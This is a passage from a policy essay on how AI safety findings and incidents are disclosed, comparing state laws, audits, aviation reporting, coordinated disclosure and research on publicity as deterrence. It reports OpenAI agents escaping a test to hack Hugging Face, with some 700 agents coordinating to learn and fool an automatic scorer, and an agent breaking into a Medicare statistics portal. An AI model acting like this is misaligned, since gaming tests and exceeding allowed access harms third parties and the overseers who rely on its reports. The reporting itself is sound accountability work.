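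The table shows how much of the disclosure reaches only officials. In California, companies send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain them under the state's open-records law, and the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. That summary would show how many incidents there had been, but not which company's model was involved.

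California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. It did not apply when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. California still has to decide how to apply the law in some respects, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect those decisions to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

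The Digital Services Act goes furthest towards letting outsiders gather their own evidence. Vetted researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms, and the European Commission can fine a platform that obstructs research. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out that the AI Act contains no such right, even for vetted researchers. A researcher can therefore apply for data on how a social network recommends videos, but not for data on a hiring model. Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to open at least high-risk systems to outside researchers, and campaign groups and investigative journalists to get platform data too. They argue that paid auditors are not enough, because a large company can use its market power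 to capture them.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows what a reporting duty could and could not have changed. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

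Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

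The delay therefore had three parts: 54 days until OpenAI had a record of the breach, 29 more until it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the government. Counted from 12 August, a 15-day limit like California's would have brought the email forward by 14 days, and New York's 72-hour limit by 26. If OpenAI's staff knew before 12 August, either rule would have saved more. But no reporting deadline could have shortened the longest part, the time before the company noticed. Only better monitoring could have done that, perhaps with inspectors to check it. A deadline also helps only if the law covers the event. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach, so a definition like California's might well have left it out.

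The government's response followed the legal-powers programme closely. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to tell the government quickly about cybersecurity incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, which was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another was to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

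The government did not publish the review itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public has the detailed timeline only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. In the messages, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. With a legal duty to notify them, officials would have learned of the breach sooner, but they would still have decided what the public could know.

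### Regulators that follow, and regulators that wait

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its subpoena power, which no publisher has, to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) broke the news in October, and an FTC spokesperson then confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had begun its inquiry that summer and was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

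Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays details that Curi got from a single unnamed source. Each demand reportedly ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency also planned to make top executives testify. A newspaper can ask for such documents, but a company can refuse without giving a reason. The FTC has the legal power to demand them, but unlike the accident board, it has no duty to publish, and it must generally keep what it obtains this way confidential. The inquiry could therefore end in a settlement without the public ever seeing the evidence.

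People who would rather start with a publisher answer that regulators often act on what outsiders have already made public. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC's inquiry became known amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. The sequence may support their argument, but the FTC has not said what prompted the inquiry.

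California offers a clearer example of outsiders doing a regulator's work. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken SB 53, the state's AI safety law, when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and according to the group it had not done so. Fortune magazine reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group did not need a subpoena, because it could compare the company's public commitments with what it had published. But the complaint mattered because, under the law, the broken promise was a possible violation that carried a fine.

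Regulators can also be idle, as New York's was, and industry can weaken a law before it takes effect. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. An independent publisher can draw attention to both problems. In New York, the Comptroller checked the department's work and published the result, and the department then promised to change most of what the Comptroller had criticised.

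Public exposure of failures may even have to come before legal powers. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Australia drew up its plans for a regulator after the Medicare breach became known. Lawmakers in both places could have acted earlier, but a public failure changed what was politically possible. Advocates may be right that legal powers are missing and still need publicity to get them.

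## The case for confidential reporting and the case for existing outlets

Some people doubt that AI needs a new publisher, whatever happens to the law. Advocates of confidential reporting think findings are most useful when kept private, because companies share more and engineers can fix faults without a public dispute. Others think findings already reach readers fast enough through evaluators' own websites, newsletters and the established press, where no single editor can delay them.

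### How aviation keeps reports confidential

American aviation has public accident investigations and also a private channel for reporting near misses. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the channel to a crash in December 1974, when a Trans World Airlines flight approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. The crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

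The reporting system opened in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA, the space agency, runs it. According to the pilots' association AOPA, this keeps a buffer between the people who report lapses and the people who police aviation. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total so far at more than two million reports. A report goes through these steps:

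1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an incident or hazard, such as a near collision or a confusing airport sign.
2. Two expert analysts read it within three days. If they see a danger that needs attention, NASA alerts organisations that can correct it.
3. Analysts match the report with any others about the same event and classify it.
4. They take out the names of people and companies and blur details such as the date. They also send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and keep no record of who it was.
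5. NASA puts the anonymised report in a public database and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the database.

The scheme protects people who file reports in two ways. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The agency can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it will not fine the person who reported it or suspend their licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found that the person broke its rules in the previous five years. The person must also have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. Accidents and crimes fall outside the scheme, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities.

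An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could take reports from engineers who saw an agent bypass a company's controls. Anonymity would give them some protection from their employers, and other companies could learn from the incident. But some pilots file reports because the FAA can suspend their licences and a report protects them. AI engineers don't have licences, and few AI companies have to worry about a regulator, so a promise of immunity would probably attract fewer reports than it does in aviation.

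Hooey, who directed the system when she gave the presentation, also stresses that it is not meant for whistleblowing or accountability. Because NASA removes company names, passengers can read about a type of error but cannot find out which airline made it. They lose little, since the accident board and the FAA deal with airlines by name. If an AI scheme had no such bodies alongside it, a rejected job applicant could learn that hiring tools sometimes fail, but not whether the tool that rejected her had failed.

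### Secrecy with a deadline

Security researchers keep findings private for a limited time. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first tells the software's maker about a flaw, then publishes once the flaw is fixed or a set deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update (Willis, 2025). If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway.

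Google's Project Zero adopted deadlines because it worried about how long fixes took. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that the team had tried other policies first and that nothing else had drawn the same response from vendors. By then, vendors had fixed 1,867 flaws within 90 days or a short grace period, and another 60 had become public without a fix. Schoen (2022) reported that vendors fixed 351 of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021. These rates are high, but Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, and nearly half of the 376 reports went to Microsoft and Apple, which can afford large security teams.

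In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the company, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. AI auditors could do the same with findings whose details would help an attacker.

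Many audit findings would be of no use to criminals. If a hiring tool rejects qualified minority applicants for a sales job, for example, more applicants lose out every week the finding stays private. A short delay is still reasonable, because the vendor may spot a mistake in the figures, and the auditors of pymetrics agreed to wait 30 days. The case for a longer delay is much stronger when the finding is a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon, especially if the developer cannot quickly block it.

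### What AI schemes would make public

Much outside testing of AI is already confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rarely disclose the terms on which they give assessors access to non-public information, and sometimes the public does not learn who the assessors were. When government institutes test models before release, the public sees only what the institute or the developer decides to publish.

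Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants to make such access routine and its results more trustworthy. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as stopping the companies from assessing their own work.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot show whether a frontier developer is safe, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. The auditors they propose would examine a model's internals, its training and the company's records of safety decisions, and would interview staff. Each audit would state how much confidence it deserves on a four-level scale. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, which is not yet feasible,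 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The company's board, its senior executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redaction. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. The company could publish this summary itself, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

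This would be a clear improvement on a contract that lets the developer withhold a bad result. Outsiders still couldn't check the reasoning, so they would have to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to inspect auditors' work, as the American accounting board does. They also suggest a public tracker of each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, which a publishing institution could run. But a company with something to hide can refuse an audit. To address this, Brundage and colleagues mainly propose that governments demand audits before they buy AI systems, although they also discuss a general legal requirement.

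Shayne Longpre and various co-authors have argued for about two years that coordinated disclosure for AI should cover safety problems as well as security holes. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration version of a reporting system called FLARE-AI (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, but a researcher who finds one has to fill in a separate form for each developer. Reporting to a dozen organisations can take a day or more.

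FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single form with six required questions and up to 30 optional ones. The system suggests recipients, including developers, government security agencies and databases of AI incidents, and the researcher chooses among them. At its release, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. A finding becomes public if the researcher sends it to a database that publishes it, so the developer can't block publication. Researchers may still fear retaliation. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find bugs, is trying to get AI companies to promise legal protection for good-faith research.

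| Scheme | Who gets the full finding | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA's analysts | A minority of reports, without the names of people or companies |
| Project Zero | The software's maker | The maker, product and deadline within about a week; technical details later |
| Government testing before release | The institute and the developer | Whatever either of them releases |
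| AVERI's proposed audits | The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator | Scope, level of assurance and conclusions |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the researcher chooses | Reports sent to databases that publish them |

### When private reports outrun repair

All these schemes work only if the recipients can deal with the reports. Anthropic has tested this on a large scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source code, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and reports flaws to the maintainers.

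Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger that reveals each of these reports in stages. At first an entry shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but any later change to the details would produce a different hash. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer, the entry also shows the finding's status and severity. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw, and outsiders can check the details against the original hash. An auditor could use the same method to prove that it had not softened a finding while the company was reading it.

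A dashboard gives the totals. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had thus fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. The best-known criticism, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), uses a lower number. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, up by just 15 since September. Poireault (2026) repeated that count in Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and added that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. The German trade site KIberblick compared the two sets of figures in *Glasswing*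 (2026). It explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, and that only 217 of those are labelled "fixed" in the ledger.

The choice of count matters a good deal. In September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity noted 421 fixes on the dashboard (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By that measure, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in two months, rather than 15. Even so, the ledger's labels suggest maintainers received roughly 2,800 new reports over the same period, about 13 for every fix.

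Many of those reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days, so the share of fixed flaws should rise. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products and fix quietly. This makes confidential reporting hard to judge, because its successes may go unrecorded. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That may be because secrecy kept users safe or because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

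Part of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all, although some of the unreported flaws are duplicates. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

Maintainers then have to sort good reports from bad. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without review by an outside firm, in some cases because they had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and assessed 34. According to Poireault, 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Severity ratings were also a problem elsewhere. Among flaws that both rated, Anthropic's model rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while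 maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

In response, the curl project has since 26 October 2026 asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it handles only the serious ones in private, as *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* announced. Confidential reporting is meant to protect projects like curl, and curl decided that most minor flaws did not need that protection.

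Deadlines are meant to keep private reports from sitting unresolved, but they work only if the finder enforces them. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that in June ten undisclosed findings were already past Anthropic's 90-day limit. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter limits for reports made from January 2027, allowing 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. The policy also commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends a project large numbers of reports. Volunteer maintainers will still have limited time, so Anthropic may have to publish many unfixed flaws if it enforces its limits. If it keeps granting exceptions, some findings could stay private indefinitely.

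In a smaller case, Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that a firm called Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in other companies' software that uses a connection standard introduced by Anthropic. Fixes existed for all five flaws it had identified publicly, while many of those it had reported privately still had none. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, but researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so the repairs may instead have led to the publicity.

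Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing to publish the figures outsiders needed to measure its backlog. Few companies that receive private reports offer anything similar. A publishing institution could ask AI developers and their auditors to publish how many findings they have, how old those findings are and how many remain unfixed, since none of that would help an attacker.

### The outlets that already exist

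People who see no need for a new institution can point to many cases like that of VulnCheck, which published its criticism of Anthropic on its own blog without needing anyone's permission. An evaluator can post a paper on its website or on arXiv, a server for papers that have not been through peer review, on the day it finishes. Forum users then critique the paper, newsletter writers explain it, and reporters call. AVERI used these channels too. *The Launch of AVERI*, a post in Brundage's newsletter, announced the institute and its long paper and directed readers to an article in Fortune. A new publisher that checked everything first would be slower, and its editors might turn down good work.

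The fastest recent example is the coverage of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. On 26 August the evaluator METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report. METR also summarised its findings in a series of posts on X. By three o'clock that afternoon, New York time, Fortune had published a long article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which described how 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised and 700 of them had joined the attack.

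Shortly after noon the next day, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported the finding to a general political readership. Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI's report had not included the figure of 700, but the company confirmed that it was accurate. The outside evaluators' finding therefore reached the national press in about a day without a specialist publisher.

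The press also did some of the checking that such a publisher would do. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and asked the company about them but got no answer. She also reported a correction from METR and Redwood to the many news stories that said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The agents could already produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

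The Examiner's article the following day left some of this out. It said only that the agents wanted to get past a hacking evaluation. It called the review independent without mentioning that OpenAI had requested it and limited it to events from 7 to 13 July. Both facts affect how much the review could have found, as do the general terms of METR's access to companies.

This case was also about as favourable as an evaluator could hope for. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI had admitted that its own models were responsible. Members of Congress were alarmed, and the company's chief executive had briefed some of them. Reporters were ready for the next development, which included a startling number about one of the world's best-known companies.

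VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's fixes was a drier subject, but specialist outlets still covered it quickly. The firm posted it on 9 November, users of the technology forum Hacker News were discussing it the next day, and Infosecurity Magazine and KIberblick covered it on 11 November. Their coverage shows both the risk and the benefit of relying on such outlets. Poireault's article said the 4,866 reported flaws were almost 13 per cent of the 5,276 valid entries in the ledger, but the correct share is 92 per cent; 13 per cent is their share of all 37,966 possible flaws. KIberblick checked Anthropic's dashboard and found the higher count of fixes, but readers of the English article would have needed to find KIberblick's German one to learn of it.

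VulnCheck also did the follow-up, publishing five posts on the project between April and November. It had a business reason, because it sells data on software vulnerabilities. KIberblick points out that the November post ends with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products, which may explain its harsh tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong. A company may well do a publisher's work where there is a market for the information. But it is harder to see who would make money by spending seven months on a mid-sized vendor's hiring tool.

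Audits of hiring tools suggest that findings with no drama and no famous name may reach few people. New York's published bias audits were hard to find even for people looking for them. The Stanford-led study of hiring algorithms did get press coverage, but it had an unusually large dataset and a well-known university's press office. A team without these advantages might have reached only other academics.

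That is a guess from a few cases. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI audits get any news coverage, so neither side can show how large the gap is. A count would not be difficult, but it would have to start from a list of audits, such as the 341 academic studies that Birhane and colleagues collected, because starting from news stories would miss the audits that nobody covered. The next step would be to search news archives for each audit over the following year. The count should also separate general newspapers from the trade press, since a short item in a magazine for personnel managers may do more to change hiring software than a front-page story.

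## Whether publicity changes behaviour

News coverage of an audit matters only if somebody behaves differently afterwards. The company in the story may repair its product, which economists call specific deterrence. Other companies may repair theirs because they fear the same exposure, which is general deterrence. For an institution with a small staff, general deterrence could easily be the larger effect. If it exposed ten vendors a year and each had 30 competitors of its own, a response from one competitor in 20 would mean 15 extra repairs, compared with at most ten by the exposed vendors.

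Both effects are hard to measure. Reporters and regulators choose bad cases to expose, so comparing exposed companies with the rest mostly compares bad companies with better ones. A company may also improve because of a fine or lawsuit that came at the same time as the headlines. In the most convincing studies, none of which concerns AI, chance or something close to it decided who got the publicity.

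### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases, which went to local newspapers and trade publications, named the employer and described the violations. David Michaels, who was running the agency by 2010, called this "regulation by shaming".

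OSHA did not tell employers about the threshold, and inspectors calculated penalties by a set method. An employer with a $41,000 penalty was therefore probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA was more likely to publicise it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this near-random difference in publicity to isolate its effect. It used regression discontinuity, which fits one line to the results below the threshold and another to those above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

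Johnson looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at "peers", meaning other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The main result comes from a short calculation:

1. Peers of employers just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than peers of employers just below it.
2. OSHA often ignored its own rule. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points.
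3. If the releases alone caused the difference, the effect of one release is 0.40 divided by 0.24, or about 1.7 violations.
4. Peers of employers below the threshold averaged 2.3 violations, so a release cut violations by 73 per cent.

That percentage is less precise than it looks, because dividing by 0.24 magnifies the uncertainty along with the effect. Johnson's standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in violations that runs from about 19 per cent to more than 100 per cent. The effect also weakens with distance, falling to 0.66 violations, or about 30 per cent, when all peers within 50 kilometres are included.

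Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more but counted only peers within five kilometres. The later figure apparently includes the much larger number of workplaces farther out. Johnson (2022) says in a set of slides that a release led peers within 50 kilometres to improve three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected every one of them. The figures of 210 and 40 both depend on other researchers' estimates of how much an inspection achieves, but even by the lower one, a press release costs very little for what it achieves.

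The result held up under several checks. In the draft, Johnson tested a series of false thresholds and found no jump at any of them. Two OSHA regions had used the $40,000 rule since at least 2002, and in the years before 2009, peers of employers just above that line had fewer violations there. Johnson found no such difference in the other regions, where the rule did not yet apply. The draft also reports about half as many inspections prompted by a death or other serious accident among peers of employers just above the threshold.

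In Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted that a press release about one large fine had a long-term effect. The effect Johnson estimates does not fade over three years, although the figure for each period is rough. Foulke also objected that an employer with a hundred minor violations could escape publicity, which is a fair criticism of any publisher that reports only major faults.

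The evidence is weaker for the employers that OSHA named. They too had fewer violations at later inspections, but Johnson had only 468 such inspections to study. The result was no longer statistically significant when he excluded inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident. OSHA's policy is therefore better evidence for general deterrence than for specific deterrence.

### Why unions mattered

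To find out why so many neighbouring employers responded to a press release that did not oblige them to do anything, Johnson compared places where unions were strong with places where they were weak. He measured union strength by the share of inspected workplaces in the county that had a union, and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which stops unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees.

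| Peers within 10 kilometres | Change in violations per inspection after a press release |
|---|---|
| Counties with fewer unionised workplaces | 0.00 |
| Counties with more unionised workplaces | −1.77 |
| Right-to-work states | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Other states | −1.69 |

The releases seem to have changed nothing where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby can demand better conditions or higher pay, or threaten to leave, and that employers take them more seriously where unions are strong. According to the draft, this pattern held whether or not the peer itself had a union.

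However, the union comparison is weaker evidence than the jump at the threshold, because states without right-to-work laws also differ from other states in their politics and industries. Johnson's separate estimates for serious accidents are in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

The releases might also have worked by reminding managers that OSHA could fine them. If so, peers should have concentrated on the rules that the publicised employer had broken. Johnson found that violations of those rules and all other violations each fell by 0.22 per inspection, which he takes as evidence against this explanation. But violations of the publicised rules were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25 per cent and the others by about 15 per cent. Some managers may well have been learning what inspectors looked for.

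Customers can apply pressure too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, gives the example of Starbucks, which ended its relationship with a flavourings maker a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's safety violations. Losing one large customer may have put more pressure on the supplier than thousands of newspaper readers could.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each one, checking accounts, visiting building sites and hearing complaints. The audit agency then posted a summary online, released it to the media and sent the full report to prosecutors and the local legislature.

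Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied 373 first-term mayors who could stand for re-election in October 2004. The lottery had selected some of them for an audit before the vote and others only afterwards. On average, being audited before the vote made no significant difference to a mayor's chances, but the effect depended on what the auditors found. Where they recorded two corrupt practices, such as a rigged tender or a fake receipt, an audit before the vote cut the chance of re-election by seven percentage points, or 17 per cent. With three such practices, the drop was almost 14 points.

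Local radio made voters' reactions stronger in both directions. In a municipality with one station where auditors found two corrupt practices, the audit lowered the mayor's chance of winning by 11 percentage points. Where auditors found no corruption and there was local radio, it raised the mayor's chance by 17 points. Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters already expected some corruption and reacted when the report differed from their expectations. The lottery did not determine which places had a radio station, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for differences in education, population and political competition.

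Voting out a corrupt mayor does not guarantee that the next one will steal less. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had already been audited than in those being audited for the first time. They could make this comparison because the lottery had picked some municipalities more than once. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* counts 272 of them among 1,949.

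The audits also deterred corruption in neighbouring municipalities. When auditors visited one more neighbour, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent in places with local media, where a mayor was most likely to hear about the audit. The audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, perhaps because it is easier for a mayor to stop stealing than to manage better.

To explain the fall in corruption, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risks. In the model, fear of legal costs accounts for 72 per cent of the fall, and elections account for much less. An earlier audit also made a police crackdown or a conviction 20 per cent more likely. This strongly supports the case for legal powers first, but the 72 per cent depends on the model's assumptions and does not come directly from the lottery. The model's legal costs also cover consequences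 other than losing an election, which the researchers say may include a damaged reputation. Some of what looks like fear of prosecutors could therefore be fear of publicity.

Legal penalties did not guarantee a response either. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* examined how the same audits affected municipal officials, who do not face voters but can face severe legal sanctions. In the short run, only management practices improved, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

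### When a local newspaper closes

If publicity restrains companies, they should behave worse when it disappears. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) tested this using the closure of 33 American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. They compared 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities in the counties those papers served with facilities in places where no paper closed. The data covered penalties from 44 federal agencies, mostly for breaches of workplace safety rules.

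In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. The rise came mainly from counties that had only one newspaper. It was also larger at facilities owned by large companies and by the companies that local papers had covered most, as one would expect if the papers had been watching them.

A town's decline could both close its newspaper and lead local companies to cut corners. To separate the effect of closures from that of decline, Heese and colleagues looked at the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income away from newspapers but had no obvious effect on safety at a local factory. Newspaper closures linked to Craigslist's arrival also led to more misconduct.

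The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers could see only violations that regulators had caught, so if local papers used to help regulators find them, the real increase was larger. The average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, so at least 84 per cent of the yearly records must show none. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every figure before taking logarithms. For penalties, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether they are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. The researchers report that another statistical method supported their conclusion, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the figure of 15.2 per cent.

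### Voters who did not react

Journals tend to prefer striking results, so published studies can make publicity look more powerful than it is. To avoid this problem, seven research teams in the Metaketa Initiative agreed to run similar experiments on informing voters, set their methods of analysis in advance, and promised to publish the results whatever they were.

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the six trials that went ahead: two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, a text message or a video about an incumbent politician or party. Some messages described irregular spending that auditors had found, and all compared the incumbent's record with those of others.

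On average, the messages had no statistically significant effect on support for the incumbent. Across 24,007 observations, support rose by 0.6 percentage points among voters who got good news and by 0.4 points among those who got bad news. For bad news, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5. The messages also did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty and effort.

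This finding and the earlier Brazilian result could both be true. Ferraz and Finan measured whether mayors kept their jobs, whereas the trials measured individual votes, and a mayor in a close race can lose office because two or three voters in 100 change sides. The trials could reliably detect only changes of about five in 100 or more, so they might have missed a shift of two or three. Still, their results make it hard to argue that simply giving people the facts will have a large effect.

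How the messages were delivered may have mattered. In the main trials, each voter received the information privately and had no way of knowing whether anyone else had. Three of the teams also tried delivering it in public. When they did, good news raised support substantially, but bad news did not lower it, and one trial accounted for most of the effect. Public information may help people act together, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

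### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades were for years a standard example of successful disclosure. In January 1998 restaurants began to display cards showing a letter grade from their hygiene inspections. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores then rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades, and officials and commentators often cited the fall in admissions.

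Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that admissions fell because a salmonella outbreak was subsiding. Jin and Leslie had used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the record to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the outbreak, the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, had hit Southern California and peaked around 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when the grades arrived. They also fell in neighbouring counties without new rules, and applying the original method to those counties produced the same "effect" as in Los Angeles. The effect disappeared once Ho and colleagues corrected the method.

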